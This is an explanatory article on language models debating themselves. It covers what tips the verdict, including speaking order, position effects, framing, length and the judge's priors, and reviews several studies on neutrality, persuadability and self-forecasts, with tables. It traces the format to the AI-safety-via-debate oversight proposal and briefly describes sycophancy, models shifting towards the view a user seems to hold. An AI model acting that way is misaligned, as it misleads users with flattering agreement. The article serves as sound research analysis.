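# What decides the winner when one language model argues both sides of a question

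## How a model debates itself and what can tip the verdict

In a self-debate, one language model argues both sides of a question, and often also picks the winner. For example, a user might ask a chatbot whether the city should ban cars from its centre, and tell it to make the best case for a ban, then the best case against it, and then say which case won. The model might write a paragraph about clean air and safer streets, another about shopkeepers and people who cannot walk far, and a final sentence saying that the case for the ban won.

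That closing line may be the model's opinion. But the case for the ban also came first, the question mentioned a ban, and the paragraph supporting it may have been longer. If one of those details decided the outcome, a slightly different prompt would have produced the opposite verdict. Researchers use self-debates to get better answers from models and to find out which way a model leans, and both uses require knowing what produced the verdict.

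Each debater argues for an assigned answer, called its side, and a judge picks the winner. One model can fill both roles. A side remains the same if its label or position in the text changes. An instance is a separate run of a model, with access only to the text in its own prompt. Two instances of the same model have identical parameters, but one has access to the other's speech only if the experimenter adds it to the prompt.

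Experimenters usually hold each debater strictly to its assigned side. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) forbid debaters to concede or abandon their statements and make winning the primary objective. A speech written under such instructions is poor evidence of what the model would answer if asked directly.

### Three ways to stage the debate

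In a single-response debate, a model writes both cases and the verdict in reply to one prompt. In *Town Hall Debate Prompting*, Sandwar, Jain and colleagues (2025) told a model to invent several expert characters, run three rounds of debate among them and hold a vote. In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025) required the model to justify its initial answer step by step, argue for a plausible alternative, then make a final choice and give a confidence score for each position. They use this "mini-debate" to decide whether a question warrants a longer debate among several instances.

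The same model argues both sides and picks the winner. When it decides, its context contains the question, the instruction to argue both sides, and both full arguments in the order it wrote them. This makes it hard to tell why one side won. In the format that Fan and colleagues used, the initial answer always comes first. If the model keeps that answer, the reason could be that it came first, that the model preferred it before any arguing began, or that it was right.

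A simple experiment could test whether the order of the two cases affects the verdict. It would request the cases many times in each order and count the verdicts. No controlled study of the single-response set-up appears to have done this on a contested question. Sandwar and colleagues varied the number of characters, from 2 to 15, but not the speaking order, and their questions were logic puzzles with one correct solution. *More Bias, Less Bias* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It tested three small models, of 7 billion parameters each, which wrote a supporting argument for every option in a multiple-choice question and then chose one. The test was repeated under three random orders of the options, and accuracy varied less between orders than when the models answered directly. This is mildly encouraging, but accuracy can stay steady while individual verdicts change in both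 directions, and these questions also had right answers.

There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a model's own writing can sway its later judgement in the same conversation. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a neutral one about the normal distribution, and then rate Putin on four seven-point scales. They told the model to disregard the essay and answer from its broad knowledge. Even so, compared with the neutral condition, the ratings rose by about 2.2 standard deviations after a favourable essay and fell by about 1.8 after a hostile one. In a second study, with 900 runs, the shift was larger when they gave the model an apparent choice of which essay to write.

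Lehr and colleagues interpret the effect of choice as a sign of something like human consistency, but grant that part of the shift may come from earlier text influencing what a model writes next. GPT-4o is an old model, but *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports shifts in the stated beliefs of newer ones. The essays in Lehr's Putin experiment were one-sided, but a self-debate written in a single response leaves two opposed essays in the context. The experiment therefore can't show whether their effects would cancel or the later essay would dominate.

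Separate instances give the experimenter more control. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), two instances of one model argue opposing stances over three rounds, and a third compares the arguments and either picks a winner or declares a tie. Because the judge reads a finished text, the experimenter can withhold the debaters' instructions and any private notes, and can have the same speeches judged again in the other order. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* uses both orders and averages the two scores.

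When one model plays every role, the text each role can see matters more than the number of instances. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) states this as a small theorem. It compares a procedure in which every role runs on the same model with one long conversation that plays the roles in turn. If each role has the same instructions and the same visible history in both, then both procedures draw the next message from the same probability distribution at every step, and by induction their whole transcripts have the same distribution too. The theorem assumes that tools behave deterministically, that the choice of who speaks next depends only on visible text and tool outputs, and that any randomness in generating text is shared.

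The practical recipe in the same paper departs slightly from the theorem. It appends each new role's instructions to the full conversation so far, so the judge's context includes the instructions to argue for and against. A separate judge's context may include neither. The equivalence therefore holds only if the experimenter makes sure both judges are given the same text.

The remaining arrangement uses one model for both debaters and another for the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, staged debates about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The judge saw the question, two candidate answers and the transcript, in which a tool had marked the quotations that matched the story. The debaters also had private scratchpads. One of the four judge models, GPT-4-Turbo, also served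 as a debater, so in some debates the same model filled every role, with less information as judge than as debater.

An outside judge helps to separate the quality of the speeches from the leanings of the model that wrote them, but the result may not hold when the model judges itself. *Jagged Judges* (2026) compared how often a persuading model changed the verdicts of its own model family with how often it changed those of other families. Claude Opus was more effective against itself, by 15 to 57 percentage points in most conditions. GPT-5.4 showed a smaller and less consistent difference, and in one condition it did 19 points worse against itself. In a self-debate the same model writes both sides, so some of this advantage should cancel, but it is unclear how much. That uncertainty is a reason for caution when using findings from an outside judge as evidence about self-judging.

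### Where the idea comes from

The format comes from a safety proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018). *AI safety via debate* sought a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The human only has to judge the point where the dispute ends, not everything about both places. The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It also needs opponents of roughly equal strength, so the proposal was to use the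 same weights for both. Many later experiments replace the human judge with a model. They also tend to assign the sides, whereas the agents in the 2018 proposal chose their own answers and were free to agree.

### What can tip the verdict

Speaking order is the most obvious factor that could tip the verdict. In a sequential debate, the second debater sees the first one's speech before replying. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, instead had identical copies of a model debate simultaneously. Each copy saw all the speeches from earlier rounds but not its opponent's current one, so neither had the advantage of speaking first.

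When debaters take turns, the one who speaks last can have a last-word advantage because the opponent can't reply. Irving and colleagues found a version of this in a toy experiment that used no language. Two players took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. The honest player tried to get the classifier to identify the digit correctly, and the liar tried to make it err. With four pixels revealed in total, the honest player won 51.0% of games when moving first and 68.4% when moving second. The gap was smaller when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, with the honest player winning 83.8% of games when moving first and 86.7% when moving second. The classifier saw which pixels were revealed but not their order, so the advantage came purely from moving later.

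A position effect is a judge's preference for an argument because of where it appears on the page. It can occur even in a simultaneous debate, since one speech still has to be placed above the other. Researchers usually measure it by the flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when they reverse the order of the two arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found flip rates from 11% to 58% on legal cases. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) measured flips on multiple-choice questions and found more of them when the model was less certain, so order should affect verdicts most in close debates.

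A flip rate means little without a measure of repeat noise, the share of verdicts that change when the identical prompt is run again. Models commonly choose their words with some randomness, so a judge whose verdicts change on a rerun will also change them on a reversal. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* accounts for this by comparing its flips with how consistently the same judges decided when they had no arguments to read.

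Irving and colleagues anticipated the order problem and listed remedies. The debaters can write at the same time, or they can play two games with the order swapped, which doubles the judge's reading. The judge can also add a handicap to one side's score, as in the board game Go, where the second player starts with 6.5 extra points.

Rewording a question without changing its meaning can change the verdict, which is called a framing effect. For example, a judge might decide differently when asked whether to keep cars in the centre instead of whether to ban them. Length may also affect the verdict. Verbosity bias is a judge's preference for the longer text when the extra length adds nothing, and Khan and colleagues tried to limit it by holding each debater to 150 words per argument. Tone is harder to isolate, because rewriting a text in a different tone tends to change its content too. *AI Safety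 via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) addresses this by giving the writing model separate plans for content and style, and barring the style plan from altering the evidence, the stance or the conclusion.

A prompt can also reveal its author's opinion. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift towards the view that the user or the prompt seems to hold, so a user who mentions having always disliked the ban may tip the verdict against it without changing either side's arguments.

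The verdict can also depend on the judge's prior, the side it picks when it has no arguments to read. Irving and colleagues worried that people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. In principle, a model's prior is easy to measure by showing it the question and the two answers without the speeches and recording its choice. When Khan and colleagues did this, their model judges picked the correct answer 48% of the time, close to chance, so any priors they had did not favour the correct answer. The measurement is more complicated for models that reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) proposes that models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate exchanges between differing perspectives inside a single response, without being prompted to. Such a judge may debate the question internally even when it is shown no speeches.

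One side may also win because it has the better case. These causes can act together, so "disposition" should mean only a lean towards one side that persists when order, wording, labels and judge all vary, which a single verdict cannot establish.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose one model argues both sides of "Should the city ban cars from its centre?", one after the other, and another instance of the same model judges. The experimenter uses two speaking orders and two wordings, one asking whether to ban cars and the other whether to keep them, and runs 100 new debates for each of the four combinations. The table gives the percentage of debates won by the side that favours the ban, whichever wording is used.

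| Wording of the question | Ban argued first | Ban argued second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worded as a ban | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Worded as keeping cars | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Average | 65 | 45 | 55 |

Under the ban wording, the ban side wins 70 times when it argues first and 50 times when it argues second. Under the other wording, it wins 60 and 40 times. Arguing first therefore adds 20 points under either wording. The ban wording adds 10 points in either position (70 against 60, and 50 against 40). The average over all four combinations is (70 + 50 + 60 + 40) / 4 = 55%.

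The 55% average is the best indication of a lean, because across the four cells each side had each speaking slot and each wording equally often. But it rests on only 400 verdicts. If the true rate were 50%, the standard error (the typical gap between the observed and true shares due to chance) would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 points. The observed average is two standard errors above 50%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about one time in twenty. The result is therefore only a hint of a lean, and a cautious experimenter would run more debates before reporting one.

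The order effect is better supported. Its standard error is just under 5 points, so 20 points is about four standard errors. The wording effect has the same standard error but is half as large, so it is about as doubtful as the lean. These standard errors assume 400 independent debates. If the experimenter had written a few speeches and reused them, the true uncertainty would be larger.

If the experimenter had run only the top left cell, the ban's 70 wins in 100 debates would have looked like a strong preference for the ban. The standard error is 5 points, so 70% is four standard errors above 50%. The bottom right cell alone, with 40 wins for the ban, would have suggested a preference for cars. Running a thousand more debates in either cell would shrink the standard error but would not correct the mistake.

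The 20-point order effect is a net figure, because in a sequential debate the side that speaks first usually also stands first on the page. If having the last word added 10 points, standing first on the page would have to add 30 to leave a difference of 20. The order effect is also different from the flip rate. If a judge read the same 100 pairs of speeches in both orders, and the ban won 70 when it stood first and 50 when it stood second, the flip rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. It would be 20% if every changed verdict moved the same way, and 80% if the ban won 50 pairs only when it stood first and another 30 only when it stood second.

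More debates of the same kind would show whether the average really differs from 50%, but not why. The judge may have no prior, and the model may simply write better speeches about clean air than about parking. Or the speeches may be equally good, and the judge's prior may favour the ban just enough to produce 55%. The results can't distinguish these explanations, because the same model wrote every speech and judged every debate, and averaging over order and wording doesn't change the writer or the judge.

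To tell whether the ban's edge comes from the speeches or the judge, the experimenter has to change one at a time. One test gives the same speeches to other judges, and the other gives the original judge speeches by other models. If the edge survives a change of judge but not a change of speeches, the speeches are the likelier source. The opposite result suggests the judge is. If the edge survives both changes, the ban may have the better case, or the models may share a lean toward it.

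## Ambivalent questions with one model as author, debater and judge

In the invented car-ban debates, every verdict named a winner. A debate can also let the judge call a tie, which may be the most sensible verdict on a question that divides people. *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, by Radharapu, Revel and colleagues at Meta, measures how often models call a tie in a set-up close to pure self-debate, where instances of one model write the speeches for both sides and judge them.

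The test set has about 900 questions from ten datasets. Each question has two defensible answers, and together they cover seven kinds of disagreement. The moral dilemmas include whether a patient should undergo a procedure that will paralyse them but save four others from paralysis. Questions about causes include whether a father who stopped to help a stranger caused his son's injury in a neighbour's car. The linguistic questions give the start and end of a very short story and ask which of two events better connects them. The other kinds are unsolved problems ("Are there parallel universes?"), matters of taste, social norms and public controversies.

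Only four of the ten datasets record how people answered. For three of those, Radharapu and colleagues kept questions on which the most popular answer got at most 70% of the votes. For the other seven, they mostly relied on how the original dataset described its questions. They acknowledge that people may disagree about whether a question such as "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?" belongs in the set, so a decisive verdict is not always a mistake.

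The five models are Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o. All date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages below are a poor guide to current models.

### From neutral answers to decisive verdicts

Each model worked in four ways, and neutrality has a slightly different definition in each:

- **Direct answer.** The model answers the question, and the prompt offers a neutral option such as "both" or "debatable". Neutrality is the share of answers that choose it.
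- **Pairwise judge.** One instance writes a short case for each side. Another reads both and picks the better one or calls a tie, three times per pair. Neutrality is the share of ties.
- **Pointwise judge.** The judge sees one case at a time and rates it out of 10. The outcome is neutral if both cases get the same rating.
- **Debate.** The model debates itself for three rounds and judges the transcript in both orders. Neutrality is the share of ties.

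The table shows the percentage of neutral outcomes, averaged over the five models. Three row labels in the paper's appendix don't match its main results, and the averages here follow the main results.

| Kind of question | Direct answer | Pairwise judge | Pointwise judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matters of taste | 94 | 11 | 32 | 54 |
| Public controversies | 92 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Unsolved problems | 91 | 2 | 30 | 34 |
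| Social norms | 68 | 5 | 43 | 44 |
| Moral dilemmas | 64 | 12 | 40 | 22 |
| Causes | 41 | 4 | 42 | 21 |
| Linguistic inference | 29 | 2 | 51 | 24 |

On public controversies, the models on average gave neutral answers 92% of the time but declared ties in only 32% of debates and 4% of pairwise comparisons. Individual models differed widely. On unsolved problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave neutral answers 92% of the time but declared ties in only 7% of debates, while the figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 95% and 67%. On linguistic inference, Llama 3.1 8B gave neutral answers only 10% of the time but declared ties in 59% of debates.

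In pointwise scoring, judges gave most cases high ratings, and the two sides' ratings differed by only 1.13 points on average. On such a coarse scale, two cases can easily both get an 8, even if the judge would prefer one when shown both together.

### How much of the drop comes from the prompt

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that training models to give balanced answers may produce only a "facade of neutrality". But the debate prompt set a stricter test for neutrality than the direct prompt did. A direct answer could count as neutral if the model saw merit in several viewpoints, while the debate judge was supposed to call a tie only if both answers were "equally correct or incorrect".

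The pairwise judge instead had to decide which of two assistants had answered the user better, considering qualities such as accuracy, depth and detail. A model can treat a question as open and, without contradiction, rate one of two short essays about it as better. The largest drop is in the pairwise column, but that drop is weak evidence that the models took a side on the question.

The direct answers were also often neutral partly because of the prompt. In a test on nine of the datasets, Radharapu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the questions without suggesting a neutral answer, then had GPT-4o classify the replies. The average share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 38%. GPT-4o's debate verdicts on the same datasets averaged 32% ties, so most of the gap between its direct answers and its verdicts disappears when the prompt doesn't suggest neutrality.

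On a dataset of public controversies, GPT-4o was neutral in 94% of answers when the prompt offered that option and in 78% when it didn't, but it judged only 28% of debates to be ties. Something about the debate or the judging seems to make the model more decisive on that kind of question. On one set of moral dilemmas, the corresponding figures were 84%, 30% and 30%, so the debate made the model no more decisive than leaving out the neutral option did.

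Results from Llama 3.1 8B also suggest that the prompt's wording matters. The model called a tie in fewer than 1% of pairwise comparisons but in 62% of debates. The pairwise prompt mentions a tie once, at the end of a long list of instructions, while the debate prompt mentions it four times. The debate judge also had more text to read, so the wording may not explain the whole difference, but how often a model calls a tie clearly depends on the setup.

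Newer models are similarly sensitive to the prompt. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, factual claims with evidence on both sides and let them answer that the evidence was conflicting. On 150 claims that the dataset labelled as conflicting, the judges still ruled that the evidence supported or refuted the claim 21% to 48% of the time, even when the prompt explained the "conflicting" option at length and gave three examples of it. When the prompt only named the options, they did so 59% to 64% of the time.

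Xu also checked whether the judges had missed the conflict in the evidence. When asked about the evidence in a fresh context, GPT-5.6 Terra identified it as two-sided in 29 of the 44 cases where it had picked a direction, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. These were fact-checking tasks with no debaters, so the rates don't transfer to self-debate, but the results suggest that a judge that names a winner instead of a tie may still be able to identify support for both sides.

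### Five debaters crossed with five judges

Radharapu and colleagues had every model judge its own debates and those of every other model, to find out whether the debaters or the judge determined the outcome. The table gives the percentage of ties, averaged over the ten datasets. In each row, both debaters are instances of the same model.

| Debaters | Claude 3.5 Haiku judging | GPT-4o judging | Llama 3.1 70B judging | Llama 3.1 8B judging | Mistral 7B judging |
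|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 40 | 23 | 64 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 36 | 27 | 65 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 38 | 23 | 63 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 33 | 20 | 62 | 38 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 34 | 23 | 62 | 38 |

When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged, 8% to 11% of debates ended in a tie, depending on the debaters. When Llama 3.1 8B judged, 62% to 65% did. Changing the debaters never moved a judge's average by more than 7 points, while changing the judge could move the average by more than 50.

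The self-debates, in which one model fills all three roles, follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged 8% of its own debates to be ties, compared with 9% to 11% of other models' debates. The share of ties in other models' debates is therefore a good guide to the share when a model judges itself.

The pattern is less consistent within individual datasets. On the 43 moral dilemmas from one source, GPT-4o declared a tie in 49% of the debates between instances of Llama 3.1 70B but only 14% of those between instances of Mistral 7B. This is the most extreme case, and the dataset is small, but it shows that the speeches can affect how often the judge declares a tie even when the overall averages barely change.

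Radharapu and colleagues also infer that judges keep their initial stance whoever is debating, so that "a model's stance is likely inherent". The table can't support this, because it counts ties and not winners. Suppose a judge reads one model's debates on 100 questions and calls 10 ties, 80 wins for "yes" and 10 for "no". It then reads another model's debates on the same questions and calls 10 ties, 10 wins for "yes" and 80 for "no". The judge has changed its verdict on most of the questions, but the table would show 10% for both sets of debates.

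The idea of an initial stance also fits these questions poorly, because the models' direct answers were neutral 61% to 88% of the time, so on most questions they had stated no side to keep. The table does show that, under this prompt, the judge largely determines how often there is a winner.

Radharapu and colleagues describe the result as compatible with earlier findings that models prefer their own writing. But that preference can't explain who wins these debates, because the same model wrote both sides, and a judge that liked its own style would find it in both speeches.

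### What is known about the winning side

The appendices report ties for every combination of debater and judge, and the size of the gap between pointwise ratings, but not which side the judges favoured. The researchers must have had that information, because they turned the wins in the pairwise and pointwise tests into a probability for each side and compared these with human answers. But they published only average distances from the human split. These don't show which side a judge favoured, because a judge that always names a winner will be some distance from a 60–40 split whichever side it picks.

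In the paper's examples, judges tended to favour saving more lives in moral dilemmas, and to answer "no" where scientific evidence was mixed, as on whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections. These could be real leanings, but without counts we cannot tell how consistent they were or whether they held with different debaters.

One example, on whether people should become vegetarian, appears in full. GPT-4o's direct answer was neutral. As pairwise judge, it chose the case for vegetarianism all three times. As pointwise judge, it rated that case 8, 8 and 8, and the opposing case 7, 7 and 8. It also chose vegetarianism in the printed debate verdict.

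A lean towards vegetarianism would explain all of this, but so would differences between the speeches. The case for vegetarianism quoted the American Dietetic Association and gave a United Nations figure for livestock emissions, while the opposing case named no sources. GPT-4o repeatedly mentioned this difference in its explanations. The winning case was also longer (about 93 words to 76) and appeared first in the printed comparison. Giving the sources to the other side would help to tell these possibilities apart.

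Radharapu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o bare answers, such as "yes" and "no", without the speeches, to see whether it favored one. Judging the answers in pairs, it called a tie on 98% of the questions in one set of public controversies, compared with 18% when it read full cases. On unsolved problems, it called a tie on 84%, compared with 2% with full cases.

This may not be evidence against a strong prior, because the judge was still grading quality. Its explanations were mostly about how short and unhelpful the answers were, and two equally poor answers deserve a tie under that standard even if the judge thinks one of them is true. On linguistic inference, GPT-4o tied only 7% of the bare answers, so it evidently had a preference in many of those cases. A better test would ask the judge which answer is correct without showing it any speeches.

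*MillStone* (2025) recorded the positions of several models on contested issues before they read any arguments. The models leaned towards the "pro" side overall. On 26 issues, about a quarter of the total, their positions were nearly identical, but on 12 others at least two models differed by more than 80 percentage points. Claude Opus 4 was unusual in often refusing to take a position.

If leanings like these determined debate verdicts, changing the judge should often reverse the winner on the 12 divisive issues but rarely on the 26 where the models agreed. The crossed test's design would have allowed a check for this kind of pattern on its own questions if the winners had been reported.

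### Controls for length, order and conceding

Radharapu and colleagues limited each speech to 100 words and told the judge, in the pairwise prompt, to ignore length. The limit prevents extreme differences in length but not moderate ones, as the vegetarian example shows. They don't report whether the longer speech won more often. Under the limit, one side can also fit in more evidence than the other.

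The "yes" case came second in half of the pairwise comparisons, and the debate judge read each debate in both orders. This stops a position effect from favouring either side in the total, but the effect can still lower the neutrality scores. A judge that always chose the first speech would pick each side once per debate and never call a tie, so it would score 0% for neutrality despite favouring neither answer.

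Some of the apparent decisiveness could therefore be a preference for an argument's position in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku's 8% might come from firm views on the questions, frequent flips, or both. The paper doesn't report a flip rate, although the researchers had collected the verdicts needed to calculate one. The three repeated pairwise judgements measure only the variation between repeats.

The last control was meant to stop debaters from conceding, because a model may find some positions harder to defend, and a half-hearted speech would let the other side win. Another instance of the same model criticised each speech, and the debater then rewrote it under instructions to support its side firmly.

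The sample speeches suggest that the control was imperfect. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to defend someone who had called a man vain for filming himself giving food to homeless people. But it wrote that the critic "wrongly assumes" bad motives and praised the video, so both sides argued that the critic was wrong. In another, on whether a traditional wedding is better than a modern one, the speech labelled "yes" argued for the modern wedding. A swapped label doesn't change the number of ties, but it would credit a win to the wrong side. Anyone reanalysing these debates to find out which side the judges favoured would first have to check what each speech argued.

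## Copies of one model that try to persuade a third copy or predict who will win

A count of ties doesn't show how far or in which direction the speeches move the judge. Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025) measured this in *Bias in the Mirror* by having one copy of a model score a statement before and after two other copies argued about it. They used the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online test that places people on an economic left–right axis and a libertarian–authoritarian one. The test has no neutral answer, so they replaced its options with a scale from −10 (full disagreement) to 10 (full agreement).

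They also added some misinformation, such as the claim that 5G networks harm the population, and nonsense, such as "Drawing circles is much healthier than drawing triangles." No good evidence supports the claim about circles, so a judge that moves towards agreeing with it is probably not responding to the merits of the argument.

### A score before and after the debate

Each model first scored every statement twenty times. Copies of the model then held five four-turn debates on each statement. The first debater argued against the statement, and the second rebutted that speech and argued in favour. The first then gave a rebuttal and conclusion, and the second gave the last reply. After reading the whole debate, the judge gave the statement a new score.

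In another set of debates, the copy defending the model's initial view was told to act as a poor debater. A sample speech from this copy includes "uh" and "um" and appeals vaguely to "other stuff too". The idea was that a view must be firmly held if it survives a bad defence.

The table gives the published results in English. The first column of figures shows the standard deviation of the repeated scores, and the second shows the shift when GPT-4 paraphrased the statement and there was no debate.

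| Model | Spread of repeated scores | Shift after paraphrase | Shift after ordinary debate | Shift after weak defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.09 | 2.49 | 3.39 |
| Mistral Large | 1.30 | 0.50 | 1.85 | 4.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.48 | 1.99 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 3.45 | 3.60 |
| Llama 3.1, smaller version | 0.09 | 0.34 | 8.82 | 8.91 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
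| Qwen1.5 110B | 0.09 | 0.62 | 1.72 | 2.57 |
| Jais 13B | 0.00 | 0.09 | 5.56 | 4.78 |

These figures may cover only politics. The paper presents them as averages over all topics, but its table for politics has the same numbers in 12 of 14 columns, so one of the two tables probably contains a copying error.

Rennard and colleagues treat a small shift as a sign of an entrenched view, and conclude that the Qwen models and GPT-4 are more entrenched than the Llama and Mistral models. Qwen2 72B fits that description, but GPT-4 shifted more than either Mistral model after an ordinary debate, and shifted less than them only when the defence was weak.

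They also call the models that moved more "less biased", which confuses a model's initial leaning with how firmly the model holds it. Llama 3.1 70B was among the most consistently progressive models in its initial answers, yet it moved by 3.45 points.

### What a small shift can mean

A shift can also strengthen the original view. In one printed example, the judge scored a statement supporting adoption by same-sex couples at 8 before the debate and 10 after it. This counts as a two-point shift, but it is hardly evidence that the model would easily give up its view.

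A small average may also hide large movements in opposite directions. When Mistral Large worked in Chinese, its repeated scores had a standard deviation of 2.64, but its average shift after ordinary debates was only 0.39. If scores vary as much after a debate as before it, the average of five scores has a standard error of 2.64 / √5, or about 1.2 points. Chance alone should then shift the score on a typical statement by around a point, so an overall figure of 0.39 is hard to explain unless rises on some statements cancelled falls on others. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), which includes groups of three GPT-5.6 Terra copies, avoids this problem by comparing each member's choice before and after the debate.

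The speaking order is also a problem, because the side that agrees with the statement always speaks last in the printed prompts, which may give it an advantage. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* avoids sequential debates for this reason. If speaking last helps, a judge that starts at −8 has 18 points of room to move towards the closing speaker, while one that starts at 8 has only 2. The size of the shift would then depend partly on whether the model happens to agree with the statement as worded.

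To fix this, the experimenter would have to run new debates in which the side that disagrees speaks last. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) points out that the second debater's speeches answer the first's, so the exchange wouldn't make sense if the finished speeches were swapped.

The final prompt also reminds the judge of its first score. This could keep the new score close to the old one, and a model that only repeated the number would look entrenched. Or the judge might change its score because being asked again can imply that the user expects a change. In the printed example of a weak defence, the judge first gave −8 to the statement that a company's only social responsibility is to deliver profits. The prompt after the debate gave its original answer as 8, and the judge then answered −2. The missing minus sign may be only a misprint, but if the model received that prompt, the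 false reminder could explain some of the six-point move. A useful control would repeat the question with the reminder but no debate.

Some of the shifts after debates were only slightly larger than those after a paraphrase, so little of the movement can be attributed to the debates. On statements about religion, Qwen2 72B moved by 4.52 points after ordinary debates and 4.41 after a paraphrase. On morality, GPT-4 moved by 2.44 points after debates and 2.28 after a paraphrase.

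The weak debater offers a better clue to whether the judge responds to the arguments. A judge that does should move further towards the other side when its initial view is poorly defended. Mistral Large's average shift rose from 1.85 to 4.79 points with the weak debater, as expected. The smaller Llama model moved by nearly 9 points in both conditions, so the quality of the defence seems to have made little difference. This looks more like deference to whatever comes after the first answer than responsiveness to the arguments.

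### Other languages and human readers

GPT-4 and Mistral Large repeated the test in Arabic and Chinese, Jais in Arabic, and Qwen2 in Chinese. Rennard and colleagues report that models change position more easily in Chinese and are more rigid in Arabic. After ordinary debates, GPT-4 shifted slightly more in Chinese (1.69) than in Arabic (1.50), but Mistral Large shifted much less in Chinese (0.39) than in Arabic (2.45). Opposite results from two models are too little evidence for a general claim about either language.

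Twenty people also scored 16 of the statements before and after reading debates written by a model. Their scores changed less than the models' on most topics, but more on misinformation and nonsense. None of them changed their score by even one point on whether abortion should be illegal when the woman's life is not in danger.

The researchers chose twenty people to match the twenty repeated runs, but the runs all sample one model's answers, whereas each person has their own opinions. People may also stick to a score because they want to look consistent. The comparison therefore gives only a rough idea of how firm the models' views are by human standards.

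### The same statements in a 2026 study

All the models in *Bias in the Mirror* date from 2024 or earlier. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) also used the 62 Political Compass statements, with Qwen3 8B and 32B, Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3 70B. Some of these models are newer, but none is a leading 2026 model.

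Their main experiments consist of nearly 150,000 simulated conversations. The tested model first gives its view of a statement, and then one or two simulated users argue with it for five turns. Other models label each of its replies as challenging, qualifying, accepting or extending the user's argument. The researchers count accepting and extending as "adoption". They separately record "conversion", which is when a model that began on the opposite side ends on the user's side.

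In one version, each simulated user has a political orientation and an assigned position, which need not match. For example, a left-wing and a right-wing user can both reject the statement about company profits, the first because of worker exploitation and the second because of national industry. This separates the position from the reasons given for it.

The models favoured progressive positions, meaning those the Political Compass scores as left-wing. By the fifth turn, they adopted the user's argument in 68.4% of conversations when it supported a progressive position and 26.7% when it supported a conservative one. Models that began on the opposite side were also more likely to switch to progressive positions than to conservative ones, by an adjusted 23.7 percentage points, so initial agreement doesn't explain the whole gap.

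A model can therefore resist persuasion in one direction and give way in the other, and an average shift that ignores direction would hide this difference. A shorter exchange would also have made the same models seem harder to persuade, since adoption on the first turn was only 40.3% for progressive positions and 7.3% for conservative ones.

The reasons also mattered when the position stayed fixed. The adjusted chance of adoption was 13.6 points higher for left-wing users than for right-wing users. The users never stated their politics, so the models were responding to the arguments rather than to a political label. Elbouanani and colleagues had people check whether the arguments were of comparable quality but don't report the result, so some of the gap may reflect better arguments rather than a political lean.

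Most of these conversations had one user, so deference to that user could explain some of the adoption. In the version closest to self-debate, two users from the same model family as the judge took opposite sides, and the speaking order was balanced. Left-leaning users still had higher adoption rates than right-leaning ones, so simple agreement with the current speaker is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

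The lean also depended on the training data. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3 8B on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia whose political content leans further right. The adjusted gap in adoption between left-wing and right-wing users was 13.1 points after the Wikipedia training and −1.2 points after the Grokipedia training. A view that holds up well in debate may therefore still change if the model is trained on different data.

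### Forecasts that add up to too many wins

Prasad and Nguyen asked debating models to predict whether they would win. Ten models from early 2025 or before, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each debated a copy of itself on six policy motions. One motion was that governments should move from running space programmes to regulating private ones. The researchers told each copy in the prompt that its opponent was an identical copy with the same competence. After each of its three speeches, a copy privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory, and the researchers treated the bet as the copy's estimate of its percentage chance of winning.

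The table shows the average bets under four prompts, with 60 debates and 120 debaters in each condition.

| What the prompt added | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent is an identical copy | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| The opponent is an identical copy and the odds are exactly even | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Consider how the opponent could win | 67.0 | 68.2 | 70.1 |
| The opponent is a highly skilled debater | 63.9 | 67.5 | 70.6 |

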